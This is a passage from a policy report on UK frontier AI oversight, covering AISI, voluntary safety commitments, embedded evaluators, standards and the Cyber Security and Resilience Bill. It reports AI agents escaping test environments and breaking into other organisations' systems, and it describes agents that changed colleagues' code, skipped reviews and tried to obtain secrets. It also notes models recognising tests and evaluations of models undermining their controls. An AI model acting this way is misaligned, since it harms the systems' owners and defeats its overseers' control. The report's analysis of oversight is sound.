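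Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely, and Narayan announced no terms for the future. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models but added that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

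Even with full access, AISI cannot stop a release, which was the complaint raised in the Lords in June. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) records that in October Narayan urged companies not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. He had no power to compel them. On the day AISI's letter came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Anthropic itself decided to delay and for how long.

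### Institutes in other countries

Most of AISI's counterparts have no more legal power than it does. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act.

| Body | Where it sits | Legal power over developers | How it gets access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | None | Voluntary agreements |
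| CAISSI (US) | Commerce Department | None of its own | Voluntary agreements, and a part in the administration's pre-release testing |
| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can impose fines | Legal right under the AI Act |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | A government technology agency | None | Cooperation with companies |
| AI Safety Institute (Singapore) | Nanyang Technological University | None | Cooperation with companies |
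| AI Safety Institute (Australia) | The government's industry department | None | Cooperation with companies |

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), although its main job stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April 2026 it hired a director who lost the job within days, and the successor resigned after a few months.

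CAISSI has also stopped publishing its regular safety assessments, and its staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. The White House told The Information that it was moving three senior CAISSI officials closer to the president's advisers because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

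AISI has about eight times as much money as its American counterpart and has kept publishing, yet in September the Americans went first. Developers listen to the US government because they are based in the United States and it can restrict their exports. AISI's expertise gives companies a reason to want its help, but it could not outweigh a request from their own government.

Another limit is that an institute which only tests models may not learn about incidents unless somebody has a duty to tell it. News of the Medicare breach, for example, was slow to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute.

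The institutes also work together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK and other governments agreed to form an international network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Since then, several institutes have run joint exercises, giving the same models the same tests, at first in different languages and later with the models acting as agents. They wanted to learn why results vary between institutes and to agree on better methods. The early exercises used openly available models, which avoided the problem of access but left out the unreleased systems that worry governments most.

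The network's members also share tools. Several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Shared software makes it easier for one country to repeat another's test, which may prove more useful than formal declarations, but institutes still need access to models to test them.

### Should AISI have statutory powers?

Labour first planned to establish AISI in law. The AI bill that Kyle was preparing in 2024 would have made it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The plan lapsed with the bill. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that AISI was committed to scientific research, and restated the policy of leaving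 most AI to existing regulators, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

Some campaigners want to go much further than Kyle did. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the regulator monitoring development and enforcing the ban. The argument for choosing AISI was its technical expertise. A new regulator would struggle to hire the same people, and without them it would have trouble judging what developers told it.

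The incidents of 2026 brought new support for giving AISI statutory powers. After the Hugging Face breach, a Commons committee asked ministers in a letter published by UK Parliament whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits in the Lords without a party, then tabled three amendments to the CSR Bill (12, 85 and 86) on such powers.

According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, his reasons included the Hugging Face breach and the similar incidents that Anthropic then found in its own records. Both companies had been running internal tests, which AISI had no right to inspect.

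The main argument for keeping AISI a scientific body is that developers would be less candid with a regulator. De Zoete credits AISI's "trusted relationships" for its ability to test models that are much more capable than earlier ones. Developers let AISI look for weaknesses partly because it helps to fix them and cannot punish the company for having them. If the same people could impose fines, companies' lawyers would probably want to vet every exchange. AISI would also have a conflict of interest if it had to decide whether a developer was to blame for the failure of a safeguard that AISI had advised on.

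Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British firms become trusted testers, to set requirements for the independent testing of AI in critical infrastructure, and to research ways of verifying developers' claims and tracing what AI agents do. They warn against stretching its technical staff too thinly. Their plan would make AISI useful even when a developer refuses it access, which is sensible after September, but it would not restore that access.

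Britain already separates investigation from regulation in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch has legal powers to obtain evidence after a crash, but it does not punish anyone, and its safety recommendations are not binding. The Civil Aviation Authority is the regulator. AISI could likewise have a right to inspect models and internal tests, while a separate regulator, of the kind the Commons business committee favours, decided what developers had to do about the findings. AISI would then no longer need companies' permission to inspect, though companies would still have reason to be cautious because the findings might reach the regulator.

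Statute could also protect AISI from its own government. It now works from the Prime Minister's office, which gives it influence while the Prime Minister is interested but leaves it vulnerable if he or a successor loses interest. CAISSI shows how quickly a testing body can lose its leaders and stop publishing. An Act could give AISI a duty to publish its findings, a secure budget and a director whom ministers could not easily remove, none of which would require the consent of a developer or the US government.

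A right of access would be harder to enforce. It would be strongest over Google DeepMind in London and over work that American developers do in their British offices. For an unreleased model on a server in the United States, AISI would still need the company to cooperate. If the White House had asked for a delay, the company could comply with only one of the two governments.

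## How far do voluntary promises and technical standards constrain developers?

Developers made their fullest set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to them at an AI summit that Britain and South Korea held in Seoul, including the leading American developers, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the twenty.

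### What companies promised at Seoul

Each company promised to publish, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, a safety framework explaining how it would manage severe risks. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists what the framework should cover. The company has to assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It has to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how it will stay below them. If no safeguard can keep a model below the thresholds, the company promises not to develop or release it.

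That last promise goes further than anything in British law. But the companies set the thresholds, choose the tests and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. They may later change their approach if they publicly explain why, and may withhold some commercially sensitive details.

The commitments also gave Britain little, even though it was a co-host. Companies should share confidential details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, meaning those of the countries where they have their headquarters. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in the United States, so Anthropic does not seem to have broken the Seoul commitments by withholding Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

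Many companies missed the Paris deadline or met it only in part. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, graded the original 16 signatories and gave none of them more than a B-, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. Six got an F. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's list did not include Mistral or any of the three Chinese signatories.

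A published framework may still promise very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The paper accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and it graded what companies had written rather than what they had done. Its more damaging finding is that the commitments are too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them. The Seoul text has no procedure for deciding that either, so nobody had to rule on whether the 2026 break-ins breached it.

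### How a company's safety framework works

OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of dangerous ability (biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. In the April 2025 edition, a model reaches High for self-improvement if using it is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI tests the model against that description. If the model reaches High, OpenAI must have stronger protection against theft in place. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

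OpenAI applied the framework in August 2026, when it updated GPT-5.6 with two new models. It judged that neither reached the High level for self-improvement and gave both the same safeguards as the original GPT-5.6. It tested them at the highest reasoning setting to find the most they could do. This is a sensible method, but an outsider would need to see the tests to know how close the models came to High, and OpenAI's own managers make the final decision.

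Anthropic set a different threshold for the same danger. In the spring of 2025 it said it would add security protections if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. OpenAI's threshold was based on how much a model helps the company's staff, which can't be converted into Anthropic's test of whether a model could replace a researcher. If both companies announce that their latest models are below their thresholds, the public still cannot tell which model is closer to improving itself, or whether either threshold is in the right place.

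Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels with increasingly strict safeguards. Anthropic promised to define the fourth level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the then-current policy described the abilities that would trigger the fourth level but lacked the detailed early-warning tests Anthropic had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised the system in October 2024.

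Anthropic disclosed the change in a marked-up document on its website. The Seoul commitments allow companies to revise their frameworks, and sometimes they should, because a promise written in 2023 may prove badly designed. But a company can also remove the part that would have been hardest to meet and still comply fully with its current policy.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. A short visit had proved inadequate earlier, when two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement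 they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

In September Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". On 29 September leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They voluntarily agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside evaluator and oversight by a board committee. President Trump called the agreement morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord did not name a common auditor or a single testing method, so each company could negotiate its own terms.

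Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish.

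OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, whose access varies considerably. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Limits on access or publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute; no veto |
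| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, over four months | OpenAI can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, over six weeks | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
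| METR at OpenAI | Whether models behave as their makers intend | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, by analysing the inner workings of models | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined in detail |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report a refusal to confirm. This restriction keeps gossip out of the reports, but it could also keep out a warning from an employee who disagrees with the company's account.

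Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the staff's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The terms still fall well short of Altman's September promise, which an employee would understand to include talking to colleagues.

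The evaluators' independence is also hard to secure when the developer chooses them. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But one of its partners, the consultancy Accenture, makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or report.

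Even so, METR has regular access to Anthropic's internal work, while AISI has no such access to any developer. METR can see a model during training and internal deployment, when the incidents of 2026 happened. It cannot order Anthropic to stop, and it keeps its access only as long as Anthropic consents.

### The King's principles

The newest set of promises is much less specific. On 4 December 2026 King Charles launched ten Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace, named after the house in Scotland where he had gathered developers in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that works on relations between Europe and America, ran the confidential discussions that produced them. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped develop the text, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

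The companies agreed to the principles but none formally signed them, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). Royal sources cited the companies' part in the drafting and their attendance at the palace as signs of support. Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and Arm also sent people to the launch, but attendance is weak evidence that a company has accepted an obligation.

The principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", works for the good of people and nature, and spreads its benefits and burdens fairly. They reserve for humans any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny a person care or liberty. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a line saying that developers and the businesses that use their models should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles also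 call for international agreement on red lines for bioweapons, attacks on critical systems and AI that copies itself.

The principles set no deadline, reporting duty or penalty. The Seoul commitments at least required each company to publish a document by a certain date, so outsiders could see which companies had not. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation did not intend to design a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to judge the principles as a failed attempt at one. They may help by giving governments agreed language for a later treaty. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers now had to put them into practice, with clear accountability at every stage of a system's life. Technical standards are the usual way to do that.

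### Who writes technical standards

Most AI standards come from a few bodies in which experts from companies, governments and universities negotiate a text until they broadly agree. ISO and IEC are global organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Britain's BSI. Their joint AI committee produced ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. CEN and CENELEC, European bodies to which BSI still belongs, are drafting the standards that support the EU's AI Act and missed their original 2025 deadline. ETSI, based in France, specialises in telecommunications and digital technology and has members worldwide.

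The kind of standard matters as much as who writes it. ISO/IEC 42001 covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records. An auditor can certify that a company has these in place without testing any of its models. Anthropic obtained this certificate in January 2025, more than a year before its agents broke into three organisations' systems. The certificate did not guarantee how a particular model would behave in a badly configured test, so the break-ins do not mean that the auditors made a mistake.

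ETSI EN 304 223 is more technical and sets minimum cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. It grew out of a voluntary code that the British government published in January 2025, and ETSI announced the finished standard a year later. It has 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal, and assigns duties to developers, the organisations that run AI systems and those in charge of the data.

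Under the standard, a developer must assess threats, keep track of its models and data, and protect its development environments. If an AI system connects to other systems, it should get only the permissions it needs. The developer must test security before release and prepare an incident plan, and whoever runs the system must log what it does. Some provisions are mandatory for anyone claiming to comply, while others, such as using independent security testers, are only recommendations.

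The standard deals mainly with attacks on AI systems, such as theft of a model, tampering with its training data, or hidden instructions that trick it into misbehaving. In most of the incidents of 2026, however, AI systems attacked other people's computers. Limited permissions, separate test environments and good logs help with both problems, so a developer that followed the standard carefully would probably have fewer escapes. But ETSI set no level of ability at which a developer must keep a model from the public, and the standard applies to simple business chatbots as well as to the most capable models.

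### How a voluntary standard gains force

Standards are voluntary until someone with leverage requires them. A large buyer can write a standard into its contracts. The British government, for example, requires suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate of basic security, for some public contracts. Insurers can ask about a standard before they offer cover, or charge more to firms that do not meet it. Courts can also use a recognised standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

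Britain has turned a voluntary code into law before. In 2018 the government published 13 guidelines for the security of internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras and smart speakers. ETSI turned them into a European standard in 2020, and Parliament passed an Act in 2022. Since April 2024 the law has required manufacturers selling these products in Britain to avoid universal default passwords, provide a way to report security flaws, and state how long they will supply security updates. The process took more than five years and made only three of the 13 guidelines compulsory. The AI security code has also become an ETSI standard, but Parliament has not made it law.

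The EU links standards to legal compliance in advance. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. While standards are missing, a separate Code of Practice plays a similar role for frontier models.

These pressures work best on firms that need a contract, an insurance policy or access to a particular market. A British software supplier can lose a large part of its income if a government department demands a certificate the supplier lacks. OpenAI or Anthropic would lose a much smaller share, and a department that wants their newest model may have few alternatives. Standards are therefore more likely to change how British businesses use frontier AI than how American developers train it, at least until lawmakers in a large market make them mandatory.

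### Why tests are hard to standardise

Few tests of frontier AI can be repeated as reliably as those for a cycle helmet. A helmet standard can specify a drop from a set height onto a hard surface and the largest impact the helmet may let through, and another laboratory that repeats the test should get much the same result. An AI model's score depends on the tools it has, the computing power it may use and the testers' skill at getting the best out of it.

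Unlike a helmet, a model may also recognise that it is being tested, and earlier joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that this affects how it behaves. Standards committees also often need several years to agree on a text. At the pace AISI has measured, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would double many times in that period, so a pass mark that looked demanding at the first meeting could be trivial by publication.

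Standards can still specify how to run and report an evaluation. They could require testers to disclose which tools and how much computing power the model had, how they looked for signs that it recognised the test, and who checked the results. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds would remain different, but outsiders could compare the evidence behind them. AISI's planned international standards could start with these requirements. Requiring models to score below a certain figure would be premature for most of the dangers that worry governments, because nobody yet knows how well such scores predict harm.

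### How much to expect from voluntary methods

Voluntary arrangements can move quickly. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators and had METR inside the company by mid-October, whereas Labour's promise of binding rules is more than two years old. Developers also know more about their systems than any legislature does, and they can be candid more easily without the threat of a fine. The Seoul commitments brought in companies from the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates without a treaty, which no single country's law could easily have done.

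But the quick progress of 2026 followed a series of embarrassing break-ins, when OpenAI and Anthropic badly needed to regain trust. Companies may offer less once public attention moves on. By November, OpenAI's terms for its assessors were already weaker than what Altman had promised in September, and no one could make the company keep that promise.

Competition weakens voluntary promises, because a developer that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that does not. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change and judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A company can reasonably want that freedom, since holding back alone may not make the world much safer. But if every developer reserves it, the least careful one can lead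 the rest to lower their standards.

Voluntary promises constrain developers most when they are easy to keep or would be embarrassing to break. They are least dependable for the most important decision, whether to hold back a valuable model that a competitor is about to match. A law could keep the frameworks and the embedded evaluators but forbid developers to weaken or abandon them. It would not make the tests more accurate, and lawmakers would still have to decide how much should depend on the results.

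## What does the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill change for AI?

The Cyber Security and Resilience (CSR) Bill is the one piece of legislation that Andy Burnham promised to pass. Ministers introduced it in November 2025 to update the rules that make power companies, hospitals and other vital services protect their computers, and added a clause on AI agents eleven months later.

### How the bill works

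The bill amends the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which put an EU directive into British law. The regulations already cover operators of essential services in energy, transport, water, health and digital infrastructure, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing companies, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. These organisations must protect their systems and report serious incidents to one of twelve regulators, most of which oversee a particular sector.

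The rules cover other causes of disruption as well as hacking. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* lists power cuts, equipment failure and human error among the risks. If an AI agent accidentally shut down a hospital's records system, the hospital would have to respond much as it would to a flood in the server room.

The bill extends cyber security regulation to data centres, firms that remotely control large amounts of electricity demand, and the larger managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. In a statement published by UK Parliament, ministers said that criminals were using managed service providers, data centres and other suppliers as new routes for attacks.

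The bill speeds up incident reporting. According to Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, an organisation must send its regulator brief details within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a full report within 72 hours, and must also notify the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The bill also widens the definition of an incident to include events that could harm a system's security but have not yet done so. Under a further change from ministers, described by Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, organisations deciding whether to report would have to consider any compromised data relating to the service, not only data about its users.

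Regulators will also be able to designate "critical suppliers", the companies that essential and digital services depend on most, and impose security duties on them. In theory, these could include AI developers. A regulator would have much more reason to consider designating a frontier model's supplier if an electricity company relied on the model to run its control room than if staff only used it to draft letters.

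The bill also gives ministers 11 powers to change the regime through secondary legislation, which ministers write under an existing Act and Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend. According to the UK government's *Futureproofing* (2025), ministers can add a new type of service if it is essential to the economy or daily life. They must consult the people affected and win Parliament's approval. They cannot use these powers to add criminal offences to the penalties or to regulate anything unconnected with networks and information systems.

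These powers may eventually matter more for frontier AI than the clause that mentions AI. If hospitals and banks came to depend on two or three models, a minister could argue that supplying those models had become an essential service, and bring their developers under the rules without a new Act. But the rules would still have to be about the security of computer systems. They could cover the theft of a model or an AI agent's escape from a test environment, but probably not a model's ability to explain how to make a biological weapon.

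| Who | Position under the bill |
|---|---|
| A hospital or power company using AI | Must manage the risks to its systems and report serious incidents, whether or not AI caused them |
| A large data centre running AI models | Must protect its own systems and report incidents that affect them |
| A developer that also sells cloud computing | Already covered for its cloud service |
| A developer whose model an essential service uses | Covered only if a regulator designates it a critical supplier |
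| A developer testing a model internally | No routine duties; the AI clause may apply after an incident |

### Why ministers first left AI out

In February 2026 a Commons committee considered amendments that would have required specific reporting of AI incidents. The minister replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming AI would give "undue priority" to one source of risk, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. He said the government was dealing with AI risks mainly at the point of use, and through bodies such as AISI. The MP who proposed the amendments withdrew them.

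This position makes sense for attacks by people who use AI. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the NCSC has reported a marked rise in these attacks since September. But it said the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses faster, more cheaply and more persistently. A water company that fixes those weaknesses is safer whether a person or an AI agent is looking for them. The bill can therefore reduce a large part of the threat from AI without mentioning AI.

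Incident reporting works less well when an AI system causes the incident. The NIS Regulations rely on the victim to report it, and the victim may not know it has happened. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's agents had broken into had not noticed until Anthropic told them. A victim that notices can still describe only the damage, because the records that explain an agent's behaviour usually belong to whoever was running it.

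By July, senior lawmakers were warning that the bill did not deal with AI effectively, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*. Members of the House of Lords then proposed several amendments to change that. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes one from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones that would have added "an AI product or service" to the regulated digital services, alongside search engines. They wanted to know whether the bill already covered language models and AI agents. Lord Birt and Lord Londesborough proposed adding companies that create or distribute software, which could have covered most developers.

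Baroness Harding proposed a further report on an incident's likely root cause, usually within a month. This would have suited AI incidents, since OpenAI needed about five weeks to publish its full chronology of the Hugging Face breach. Other peers wanted to narrow the bill. Lord Ravensdale would have reserved critical supplier status for companies whose failure could spread across the economy, and Baroness Neville-Jones would have limited the definition of an incident to events likely to cause harm.

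Baroness Lloyd, the minister handling the bill in the Lords, rejected extending it to developers in a September committee debate. The government had already defended the regime's narrow scope, saying in a July debate published by Westminster Brief that "we regulate only where we must". It also resisted Lord Birt's plan for a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which would have recommended new sectors for regulation as threats emerged, Mondaq reported.

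Ministers were willing to enlarge the bill in other ways, and proposed 64 amendments, including powers over high-risk technology suppliers. Lord Holmes, who has long campaigned for AI legislation, warned that these powers could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them. If ministers considered an AI supplier a threat to national security, they might be able to use such powers against its British customers, which are much easier to regulate than a developer abroad.

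### The kill switch

The most drastic proposal was a power to switch off AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who later introduced the bill to ban ASI, put it forward in the Commons in spring 2026 with support from the campaign group Control AI. Eleven other MPs signed it, including seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. Among them were George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, and John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party.

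*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defined such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

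Data centres would have had to prepare for such an order by installing the necessary equipment, setting up secure communications with the government and holding regular exercises. Failure to do so would have been a criminal offence. After a shutdown, a data centre would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

The amendment had substantial safeguards. The Secretary of State would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. If officials closed premises or turned systems off themselves, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the action or order compensation. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that operators would get as much notice as possible, but the amendment required written notice only of action already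 taken. That is probably unavoidable in an emergency, but it means the court could correct a mistake only after the data centre had been shut down.

The amendment would also have done less than its supporters suggested. Andrea Miotti, Control AI's chief executive, said it would help if the government had reason to believe that somebody was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. But the text covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, which would exclude a developer's secret prototype. If such a prototype escaped from a British data centre and attacked the electricity grid, the emergency might not meet the amendment's definition.

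The government did not endorse the amendment, and the Commons passed the bill without it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the Lords after the summer's break-ins. He called the powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

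The Cabinet Office's reason for refusing, that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off", is right about a model running in the United States. But it is not a reason against switching off a dangerous system in a British data centre, which the Commons amendment was about. According to Howse, ministers were themselves exploring powers in early September to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks, so they evidently thought some emergency action inside Britain could work.

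Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that emergency powers were necessary but solved only half the problem. He said Britain's reliance on foreign technology already gave other countries and overseas companies a kill switch over its infrastructure. Civo would gain if customers moved to British suppliers, but the American restrictions on Anthropic's exports earlier in 2026 make his concern hard to dismiss. Switching off a model that hospitals depend on could also do serious harm, and the Commons amendment did not require anyone to arrange a replacement.

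### The October clause

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan said the government was looking at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that any reporting duty might fall only on the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its own AI amendment in the Lords. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the government find out how cyber security incidents involving AI happen and stop them happening again. Secondary legislation would follow after consultation with industry.

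Critics soon disagreed about how broad the clause's powers were. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a much narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

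The wording that Miller quotes counts against the broadest reading, because it makes the power depend on an incident with a particular cause. On that wording, ministers could not inspect a developer merely because it had built a powerful model, or require every frontier model to pass a test before release. A criminal who deliberately used an AI agent to attack a hospital would not obviously trigger the power, because the agent would be doing what its operator wanted.

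But a narrow trigger can still lead to an intrusive investigation. To find out why an agent escaped, officials would probably need the developer's logs and the instructions it gave the agent, and they might want to rerun the model under the same conditions. Smith's account is more persuasive about what could happen after an incident than about everyday regulation. How intrusive an investigation could be will depend heavily on future regulations, which ministers will have to consult on.

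The power could also legally reach developers abroad. Whether it applies depends on what happened to an AI agent, and an agent running in California can cause an incident in Leeds. But a Chinese developer with no offices or customers in Britain could ignore a demand with few consequences.

Smith also argued that a developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model, even an open-weight one. That route existed before October and doesn't depend on an AI incident, but a regulator would have to designate the developer first. The route would be awkward to apply to open-weight models because the developer no longer controls the weights.

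Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked in the Commons in November for an example of what the clause would cover. The minister said he might have to write to her, according to Miller. That was a poor answer after AI agents had escaped over the summer, though the well-known cases may not have helped him much, since neither Hugging Face nor an Australian statistics portal is an essential British service. If the clause follows the rest of the bill in protecting essential services, the British government might have had no power to investigate either breach.

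Miller's main objection was that "you can't lose oversight you never had". A business that does not monitor its AI agents might never learn that it had an incident to report. When Miller's company, HelmGuard, began monitoring its own agents, it found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved software. One tried to obtain secrets from the company's live systems, but HelmGuard's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where staff would probably have missed them without monitoring.

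Miller wrote that the bill would also not make a company like HelmGuard report such a near miss. It does require organisations within its scope to report some near misses. A data centre, for example, must report an incident that could have had a significant impact even if it did not. Extending that duty to developers' internal tests would have covered the warning signs that OpenAI missed from May onwards. However, ministers had rejected bringing developers into scope only a month before they tabled the AI clause.

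The government also restricted the sharing of information with other countries under the bill. Telecompaper reported that it can be shared with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). The list includes the countries where most frontier developers are based, but not Japan or Singapore, whose AI safety institutes already work with AISI.

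### How far the bill had got by December

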